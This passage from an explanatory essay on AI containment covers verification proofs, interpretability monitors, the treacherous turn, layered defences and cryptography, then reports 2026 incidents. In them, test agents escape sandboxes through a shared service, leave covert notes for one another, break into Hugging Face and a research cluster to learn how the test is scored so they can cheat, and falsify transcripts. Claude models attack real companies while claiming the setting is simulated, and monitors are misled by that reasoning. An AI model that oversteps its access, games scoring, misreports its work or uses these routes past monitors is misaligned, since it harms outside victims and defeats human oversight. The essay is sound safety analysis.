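gives 1 if any of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if none is, so a single unit can express "at least one of these is true". By combining many such units, Katz and colleagues built networks whose output reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier for networks would therefore have to solve the puzzle.

As with the halting problem, this result covers networks in general, and particular ones can be much easier to verify. The same paper introduced a tool that avoids most of the cases by splitting a unit into on and off only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it on experimental networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions, each with 300 units and about 13,000 weights. They proved, for example, that a network's score for "no action needed" stays within a fixed limit when the other aircraft is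 distant and much slower, though some of their proofs took hours.

Tools have improved a great deal since then, and their makers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams, whose tools attempted 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The competition still uses the aircraft networks, but its problem sets have also included VGG-16, a much larger image classifier with about 138 million weights. A typical task for VGG-16 is to prove that slight changes to one particular picture cannot change the label.

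GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16, and a model with a trillion weights has about 7,000 times as many. GPT-3 uses about 4.7 million feed-forward units to process each token. These units turn on gradually, but if each could only be on or off, the number of possible combinations for one token would have about 1.4 million digits.

Faster computers and better tools may narrow the gap in size, but researchers would still have to define the property to prove. "The label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1%" is an exact statement about one picture. Nobody has an equally exact statement of "the model does not help anyone to release it", which would have to cover every conversation the model could have. The seL4 kernel was better suited to proof because it was small and people could write down what it had to do.

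### Proofs that use an explanation

In the two-unit network, someone who notices that the units are opposites can skip the table, because at most one unit is on at a time and so the total is at most 1. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs about small trained networks in the same way, by understanding how the networks work.

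Their networks were transformers, like GPT-3, but with one attention layer and no feed-forward step. Each had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. For four numbers from 0 to 63, the crudest proof checks all 64<sup>4</sup> combinations, about 16.8 million. But the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output, so a proof that uses this fact needs to show only that no smaller number ever attracts enough attention to change the answer. Such a proof might compare the largest number with one smaller number at a time, for each possible last number in the list, which takes at most 64<sup>3</sup> combinations, or about 262,000.

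*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives the general form of the method. A verifier program *V*(*θ*, *E*) takes the weights *θ* and an explanation *E*, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation yields a high minimum with little computation. A bad one may yield a minimum too low to be useful, but it cannot produce a false guarantee, because the verifier checks it against the real weights. The method is therefore a strict test of whether researchers have understood a network, which the dead salmon case shows they need.

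Gross and colleagues found that more understanding did lead to shorter proofs, but they also found an obstacle to proofs about larger networks. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and leaves many small errors with no pattern. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which all these errors push in the same direction. If 10,000 errors of 0.001 each have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel. In the worst case they add up to 10. This difference grows with the number of parts in the network, until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

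They suggest that later work might settle for guarantees about the typical case. That would be reasonable for a network that sorts numbers, but it is riskier for a contained system, because a hostile system could steer itself into the rare state where the errors do add up.

A follow-up by Wu and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that had learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Their verifier took about a third as long as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, the explanation was incomplete or the errors were too large. These networks are tiny, and each does a single task that mathematicians already understood completely.

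### What partial knowledge is good for

Nobody can yet know a frontier model well enough to satisfy the second of the six premises, that the builders understand how the system works. Builders can still use what they do know, most obviously to detect escape attempts. Suppose a contained system takes a million actions a day, of which ten are attempts to get out. A monitor that reads its activations catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. Staff could never review a million actions a day, but they could review the 1,009 or so that the monitor flags, nine of which would be real attempts. The first real attempt they found would be reason enough to shut the system down.

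The container still has to stop the one attempt in ten that the monitor misses. The 90% figure would also come from tests on systems that people already understood, using kinds of attempts they had thought of. A superintelligence might reason with concepts that no existing description fits, and if AI does the design work, its successor may have an architecture for which nobody has built a monitor. Finding a sign of bad intentions is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none, so it would be sensible to strengthen a container because of what a monitor found, but rash to weaken it because the monitor found nothing.

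Inspection also helps before the system is deployed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of several models before and after further training that gave the models hidden behaviours, such as a response to a secret trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours. When used to detect harmful text, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

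The same study tested unlearning, a method of stunting a model through further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. A designer might use it to weaken a system that has already read about cyberattacks before containing it. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights. On a questionnaire, the model would have appeared to know nothing about the subject, and a designer who relied on that result would have built the container for a system that knew less than the real one.

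## What capability gains do to a container

Even a correct measurement of a system's abilities can go out of date. More training, better tools or extra computing power can increase those abilities, and the container may then hold a more capable system than its builders designed it for.

### Tests and proofs

If a model tries to escape from a test enclosure 10,000 times and never succeeds, the statistical rule of three lets its builders be about 95% confident that the same model, using the same methods, would escape fewer than 3 times in 10,000. They learn very little from this about a more capable model. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier lorry than it will ever carry, but the builders can't test an enclosure against an attacker more capable than the best one that exists. They can instead give the attacker help, such as the enclosure's source code, a key or a team of human experts.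 This adds a margin of safety, but nobody knows how much extra intelligence the help is equivalent to.

A proof of noninterference remains valid as the contained system becomes more capable, because it covers every sequence of commands that any program could issue. Greater capability matters to this guarantee only where the real machine differs from the proof's model of it. One system might never detect that its requests change a processor's timing by a few billionths of a second. A more capable one might detect the change, and one more capable still might use it to encode messages. The theorem would be true in all three cases. Capability gains therefore threaten a verified container through its physical assumptions, such as those about timing, and through any part that relies on tests or human judgement.

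A system might outgrow those parts of the container by gaining an ability nobody predicted, by behaving well until it was strong enough to misbehave, or by changing until its builders no longer know its design.

### Gains that nobody predicted

An escape may take many steps, so a test of the whole escape gives poor early warning. If a plan has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the plan in about 1% of attempts (0.8<sup>20</sup>). At 98% per step, it completes the plan in about 67% of attempts (0.98<sup>20</sup>). Developers could get an earlier warning by measuring the steps separately, if they know which steps the plan would need.

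AI scores on some benchmarks have risen abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the leading models scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November the best score on the standard setup was 79%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
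|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the standard score for September, and Constantin (2026) reported the adapted score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, carries out its moves and stores its notes. Zvi Mowshowitz gave the standard scores for November in two posts that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special setup to reach 100%.

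Changing the harness can improve performance as much as a new model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled its developers. The score tripled after they turned on one setting that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and another that condensed its history when it grew long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

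Nobody had retrained the model. A builder who had chosen a container based on the first score would have underestimated the system, even if the container itself had no flaws. Solving puzzles is a different skill from escaping, and nobody has shown that the two rise together. But as with GPT-3's arithmetic, the developers could not tell the model's skill from its design.

### Good behaviour that ends

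*Superintelligence* describes what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which a container fails even though the system inside has passed every behavioural test. Suppose a system has goals that its developers would reject, and is capable enough to understand its position. While it is weak, it serves its goals best by cooperating, because open resistance would lead the developers to shut it down or retrain it. Its good record persuades them to give it more freedom. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it no longer has a reason to cooperate.

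How much a clean record should reassure the developers depends on whether a hostile system would ever misbehave during testing. Suppose they initially assign a 10% probability to hidden hostile goals, then run 1,000 trials without an incident. If a hostile system would misbehave in 1% of trials, it would get through all 1,000 cleanly with a probability of only 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004, so the developers should lower their estimate to about 1 in 200,000. But if a hostile system would behave perfectly until it could win, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the system is hostile, and their estimate should stay at 10%.

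Real systems of moderate ability probably slip when they try to hide a goal, because hiding it consistently takes skill. Systems should become able to misbehave clumsily before they can deceive people perfectly, so developers would get some warning. Developers could still waste that warning by training the system until the slips stopped, which might only teach it to hide its goal better.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI also gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The more capable model strayed less, which counts against the idea that ability always makes systems harder to control. Successful training could explain this, but so could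 the model recognising the test. The result is reassuring about GPT-6 Astra in situations like the ones OpenAI tried, but much less so about a successor that could get away with more.

Bostrom pointed out that a treacherous turn need not involve deception. He imagined an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, the only way to do this is to behave as the sponsor wants. Once the AI is capable enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain is more reliable. The lie detector that Friedenbach imagined would have found nothing wrong before then, because the AI had no plan to conceal. Even a complete understanding of the AI's goal would have helped only if somebody had worked out how a more capable AI would pursue it.

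### A design that stops being known

After a system improves itself, its builders may no longer know things they once knew about its design. The traditional picture is of a program that rewrites itself inside its container, and builders can prevent the simplest version of this by storing the weights where the system cannot change them. The AI systems of 2026 mostly improve in a different way. Companies use one model to help design and train the next, then put the new model in the container built for the old one.

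Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Over 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

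Because Claude did the rating, an error in how it judges its own contribution would directly affect the figure. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to bring in independent evaluators and expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

People can lead three quarters of the work and still lose track of the system's design, which is the part that matters for a container. If an AI proposes a new layout for the network and a person approves it because the test scores improve, the company has the full design on file, but perhaps nobody there can explain it. People also read little of what the agents do. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by IT之家, automatic systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer.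 The reviewers are looking for dangerous behaviour, so keeping up with the design would take further reading.

Rapid releases make it harder to keep knowledge of a model's design current. OpenAI was studying GPT-5.6 Sol in July, introduced GPT-6 Astra in September and had GPT-6.2 Astra by November. If a thorough study of a model's learned program took six months and a new model arrived every two, the study would describe a system three generations old by the time it was finished. A proof about the enclosure remains valid when the model is replaced. Builders who expect rapid change therefore have a reason to put more effort into the enclosure than into audits of the system.

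### Holding information and computing power fixed

The obvious response is to stop the system from gaining capabilities. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out one version of this in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He assumed the hard case, in which AI can improve itself quickly, nobody understands how it works, and commercial pressure ensures that people use it anyway. He proposed controlling what such a system knows, because builders can do that without being able to read its internal representations.

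MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of something. Drexler's procedure is as follows:

1. People give an AI that can improve AI systems an unusual task. It must rewrite a system to be as small as possible, on condition that the result can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught.
2. Specific knowledge takes up space and the system can learn it again later, so the rewriting should remove it. A list of 50,000 words averaging eight letters takes about 400 kilobytes at one byte per letter, and a general learner does not need it, any more than a newborn child does.
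3. People make copies of the compact learner and teach each one a single specialty from material they have checked, such as proving theorems or designing circuits.
4. After each task they restore the specialist to a saved state, so that it cannot accumulate clues about the outside world from one task to the next.
5. They combine several specialists to handle larger problems.

The first step should also remove schemes, because a plan to act on the outside world has to contain facts about that world, and these take up space that learning does not require. One objection is that an AI might build a plan into parts it needs for learning. Drexler answered that the rewriting could replace those parts with new, compact ones that do the same job, and nobody would have to understand the needlessly complicated originals to discard them.

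This depends on an honest rewriter. Drexler assumed that the ability to improve AI would come before dangerous goals and the power to pursue them, or that people could return to an early, harmless version and develop it differently. If that assumption is wrong, size is a weaker check than it appears. People can measure the result's size, but no program can calculate the smallest possible size in general, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. A hostile rewriter could return a learner containing ten kilobytes of plans, and people might have no way to show that a smaller one existed.

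Drexler acknowledged that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system might infer from informal knowledge about the world, and that people could combine safe specialist systems into a dangerous one. He thought the techniques could not ensure safety by themselves, but could widen the range of uses that people can recognise as safe.

Computing power has only a small place in his report, where systems work with the resources people assign them. A limit on it has the advantage of being physical, because a sealed computer cannot add processors to itself. But a system may become able to do more with the same computing power. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score also made it more efficient, and a system that writes software well might find such improvements for itself. A builder who limits both information and computing power can rule out some abilities, such as speaking a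 language the system has never encountered. It is much less certain that these limits would cap its skill at familiar tasks.

### Whether an isolated mind can outgrow its teachers

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, argued that the problem could not arise in a sealed system. In his 2012 reply to Chalmers, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, he argued that intelligence develops through constant, rich interaction with the outside world, in which a creature acts, sees what happens and corrects itself. He did not think a brain could increase its intelligence by working on itself, so a mind cut off from the world would lack the material it needed to become superintelligent. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the Global Brain.

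Game-playing programs are evidence against the broadest version of this claim. A program that learns Go only by playing against itself, as in Dalrymple's example, can become far better than any person. Heylighen can answer that Go is a small, closed world whose rules determine every outcome, while most real questions need experiments. Thought alone won't reveal which of two untested drugs works better. That seems right, and it limits what a system could discover in isolation about medicine or its own hardware.

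The argument applies to a mind that develops in isolation, but the leading models of 2026 learn from an enormous record of people's interaction with the world before anyone tries to contain them. They can then do a good deal without a connection. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, and that all the winning programs can run offline. If Heylighen is right, isolating a system slows its growth from then on, and the danger increases with every question, tool and user that people add afterwards, as AI companies do in the ordinary course of business.

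### Cryptography as a test case

Greater intelligence may also bring little advantage on some tasks. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no one can guess a random number better than chance. If builders could make escape depend on tasks like these, capability gains would not help the system escape.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligence would still face the limits of computation, information and physics, so defenders should base their safeguards on those limits. In their example, two people exchange a secret message that an AI wants to read. As the AI's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders keep their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, switch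 to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the sender uses once and then destroys. Where the key has a 1, the sender flips that bit of the message, and where it has a 0, the sender leaves the bit alone. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 knows that it was either a 1 left alone or a 0 flipped, and the two were equally likely ways for the key to act. With *m* as the message and *c* as its encrypted form,

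*P*(*m* | *c*) = *P*(*m*).

Without the key, a reader can learn only the length of a message encrypted with a one-time pad, whatever the reader's intelligence or computing power. Builders could use the same principle in a container that shuts down unless it receives the next code from a secret random list every hour. If each code has 128 bits, a guess has a 1 in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> chance of being right. To avoid a shutdown, a system would have to steal the list, disable the timer or persuade whoever sends the codes to send one, and all of these are easier for a more capable system.

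Most encryption has no such proof, because carrying enough random keys around is impractical. It relies on problems that people believe to be hard. A computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every possible 128-bit key. Intelligence cannot shorten that search if it is the only method, but nobody has proved that the widely used algorithms have no faster method of attack.

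That gap became important in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. US agencies had announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

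The companies also said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms based on different mathematics. The US agencies likewise saw no immediate and widespread threat. Neither company named the algorithms or published its methods, so outsiders cannot judge how far the weaknesses reach.

For containment, the episode counts against relying on problems that are only believed to be hard. Cryptographers had trusted these algorithms for the same reason Anthropic still gives for trusting any algorithm, which is that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." Surviving those attempts only showed that the algorithms could resist attackers of a certain ability, and some of them failed when attackers improved. The post-quantum standards have survived so far, but they haven't been proven secure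 either, and in the same week Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack against them. The one-time pad and the random code are unaffected because their security doesn't depend on the attacker's ability.

### Defenders with the same tools

One answer to the whole argument from capability gains is that the people guarding a container get better tools at the same time. The cryptography findings support this answer, since the developers found the flaws before any known attacker did. Anthropic and OpenAI tested for the flaws partly to give defenders time. AI has also helped people find an old flaw in server firmware.

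Fixing a weakness takes longer than finding it, though. Both companies are hurrying to move their own systems to the new standards and expect to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Until then, they have a known weakness that is only partly fixed. The builders of a container have an advantage over the builders of the internet, because they can switch the contained system off while they make repairs.

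Builders can fix a flaw in the container only if they learn of it, and the system inside may have the best chance of finding it. A model that reports the flaws it finds makes its own container stronger, but a model preparing a treacherous turn would hide the ones it could use. Builders can ask a less capable model that they trust more to look for flaws, but it may miss some that the stronger model would find. Some sceptics conclude that only a superintelligence could stop another superintelligence. If so, the defenders would first need one they could trust for some reason other than its containment.

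### Four layers

Builders who don't trust any one barrier can use several. Suppose a container has four layers (a verified kernel, a sealed room, a monitor on the system's internal activity, and a guard) and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all four fail together is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000.

Now add a 1% chance of a single cause that defeats every layer at once, such as a corrupt administrator with access to all of them. With *c* as the chance of the common cause, *p* as each layer's own chance of failing and *n* as the number of layers, the chance of total failure is

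*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p<sup>n</sup>*.

| Layers | Independent failures only | With a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.00% |

All four layers now fail together about 1 time in 100, a hundred times as often as before. Doubling the number of layers makes almost no difference, so the builders would do better to look for the common cause of the failures.

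A more capable adversary makes it more likely that a container's layers will fail together from a common cause. The layers probably share a power supply, a chip maker, a team of designers and some cryptography. An ordinary attacker who does not see how to exploit these shared elements has to beat the layers one at a time. A superintelligence might see how, and would deliberately attack them, so the failure rates of past attacks would be a poor guide to how well the container would hold.

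Its ability can also act as a common cause without any shared flaw. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system is within the range the builders tested, where each layer fails 5% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is well beyond it, where each fails 55% of the time. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10.

But the chance that all four fail is

0.9 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> + 0.1 × 0.55<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.0092,

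or about 1 in 109. Builders who multiplied the four rates would have been wrong by a factor of about 90, only because they were unsure what they were containing.

Defenders of layering reply that this is a reason to choose the layers well. Adding a second barrier cannot make escape easier unless it weakens the first, as a badly connected monitor might. They object that assuming a superintelligence will always find one flaw that defeats every layer credits it with magic. Layers based on physics, mathematics and people, they argue, have little in common that a single discovery could exploit. Drexler had asked which controls fail independently, so that their probabilities of failure multiply, and which share a way of failing, but he left the question open. Critics can accept all of this and still think the remaining risk is too high to justify building the system.

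Layers are most useful when failed attempts set off alarms. Suppose the system can attack the layers in turn, and each one stays open once broken. With no alarms, it needs about ten tries per layer, or 40 in all, and succeeds eventually. If each failed try has a 50% chance of alerting someone who shuts the system down, its chance of getting through one layer first is

0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18,

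and its chance of getting through all four is about 1 in 900. Vermeer and Heitzenrater rest much of their case on this effect, since each barrier costs the attacker time and gives people another opportunity to notice. They would apply it to human guards too, by requiring several people to approve a release. A system that tries to persuade three guards has to risk being reported by each of them, though if one argument works on all three, they count as a single layer.

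## How containment has been practised and where it has failed

Monitoring helps contain a system only if somebody acts on the alerts. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI agents in one of its test environments. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

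By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. All four companies had trained the models themselves, so they knew the architectures and had all the weights, but they lacked knowledge of their enclosures and of how the models would behave in them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them get it from a shared internal service, which had its own connection to the internet.

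OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this arrangement failed. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in the shared service, which Lampson would have called a storage channel. By the end of the month, some agents had also reached the internet through the service. An OpenAI team noticed both problems, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant they were. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out and started a new message board.

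The independent evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Most already had the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

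Impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, while others recognised that it was outside their task and carried on. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

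Both the barrier and the agents' conduct were at fault. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the shared service. The agents built the first message board without exploiting a flaw, using access OpenAI had given them. The message boards broke Babcock and colleagues' rule against communication between experiments.

The enclosure did better on another of their requirements, logs that the AI could not edit. Agents worked hard to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false output, all of it small-scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that they saw no agent alter the underlying source of the transcripts.

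OpenAI could have known more about the main model before testing it. A later review of one of the training runs behind it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data without permission. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not used them in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

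### An open connection at a contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents. A fourth turned up in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside contractor, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July.

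The models had no barrier to break, but they did attack real targets:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that everything was simulated.
- An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.
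- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

At first, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic revised that view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that its reasoning was biased towards judgements that let it continue. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, but the configuration error led to break-ins only because of how the models behaved.

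The researchers also tested whether an AI monitor would have caught Mythos 5. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A monitor that relies on a system's own account of its actions can therefore be misled much as a human gatekeeper can, even when the system is not trying to persuade anyone.

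Meta's case had the same origin. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a configuration error by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular said that this was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that no sandbox escape was involved. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

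Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google says the model misidentified the systems as part of the exercise and stopped each time it identified them as real. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Irregular notified the affected laboratories in late July. The public learned of Google's case in September, after a newspaper reported it. Neither Google nor Meta has released enough detail for outsiders to judge its model's behaviour as closely as they can judge Claude's.

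A single contractor's error thus affected three of the leading developers. Their enclosures looked separate but had a common cause of failure.

### How often models cross a weak boundary

After the incidents, Anthropic measured how readily its models leave a test environment when they can. In one test, it deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The September assessment used two other tests. In one, models faced tasks they could not complete without probing or breaking a simulated boundary. The other recreated the hacking exercises.

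| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Tried to cross a simulated boundary | Did something severely harmful in a simulated hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 70% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | | |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | | |

These figures measure how inclined a model is to escape, because the weakened sandbox has a way out by design. They don't show whether the model could get out of a well-built enclosure. A model that tried to escape every time would still have an escape rate of zero if the enclosure had no usable exit. A model that never leaves a weak sandbox may still be able to break out of a strong one.

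A model's inclination to misbehave also varies with the kind of misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary more often than Mythos 5, but did serious harm in the hacking exercise only a third as often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary, yet did serious harm in a third of the exercises. The models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In the hacking exercise, the newer models did serious harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

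A low rate does not protect a leaky enclosure for long if the developer runs many agents. Suppose a model takes an available exit 3.1% of the time, independently on each occasion. After 100 opportunities, the chance that it has left at least once is

1 − 0.969<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.96.

A model with a rate of 39% reaches the same chance after six or seven opportunities. Opportunities to escape are probably rarer in practice than in a test designed to offer one, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments.

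### Did anyone try careful engineering?

The first of two common interpretations of the incidents is that nobody had tried to contain these systems carefully, so the failures are weak evidence about what careful engineering could do. McKerchar takes a similar view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos. He treats the Hugging Face break-in as mainly a failure of containment, in which decades-old security fundamentals still decided the outcome.

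The contractor cases fit this interpretation well. Somebody could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the test environment. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The post also gives some evidence that better engineering helps. Anthropic searched recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case where a model broke out of the company's own sandbox software to reach outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

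OpenAI's case fits less well with the claim that careful engineering was never tried. The company had tested its sandbox, and its network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet before the agent found a way around them. By OpenAI's own account, the controls "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time. These measures were far less strict than a verified kernel or a sealed room, but they were a serious attempt by a company with ample money and expertise. The claim holds only if "careful engineering" means engineering well beyond what a leading developer considered adequate in 2026.

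The second interpretation is that any container has to withstand ordinary carelessness, so a design that fails because of open connections, ignored alerts or misunderstandings between companies is a bad design. OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July. Anthropic's experience is more troubling, because the company was already working hard on security. In spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had paused most new product features. It now says that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside contractors.

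Some enclosures, however, allow for more carelessness than others. If a computer has no network hardware, a wrong setting can't connect it. An automatic check can stop a test from starting if the internet is reachable, even when the staff are tired. People might also take more care with a machine they believed to be superintelligent.

Developers might not know that they had a superintelligent system. They test a model partly to find out what it can do, so the system in the test enclosure is often the one they understand least. The tests that failed in 2026 were also tests of hacking ability, so developers had good reason to expect attempts to exploit weaknesses.

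The first interpretation is right that these cases do not show that strong containment is impossible. But the second matters more to someone deciding whether to switch on a more dangerous system, because the people running its container would be much like those who ran the containers in these cases.

### The price of isolation

Isolation makes work slower and less convenient. OpenAI ran its shared service because agents are less useful without software, and removed it from the affected research environment after the break-in. OpenAI also paused some training to strengthen its security. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic paused tests and some higher-risk training for several weeks.

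Both companies accepted these drawbacks after something had gone wrong. Before that, convenience had sometimes taken priority. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version on tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and another version without them. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing those tasks was a mistake. That decision concerned training, but designers of an enclosure face the same temptation whenever a restriction annoys its users.

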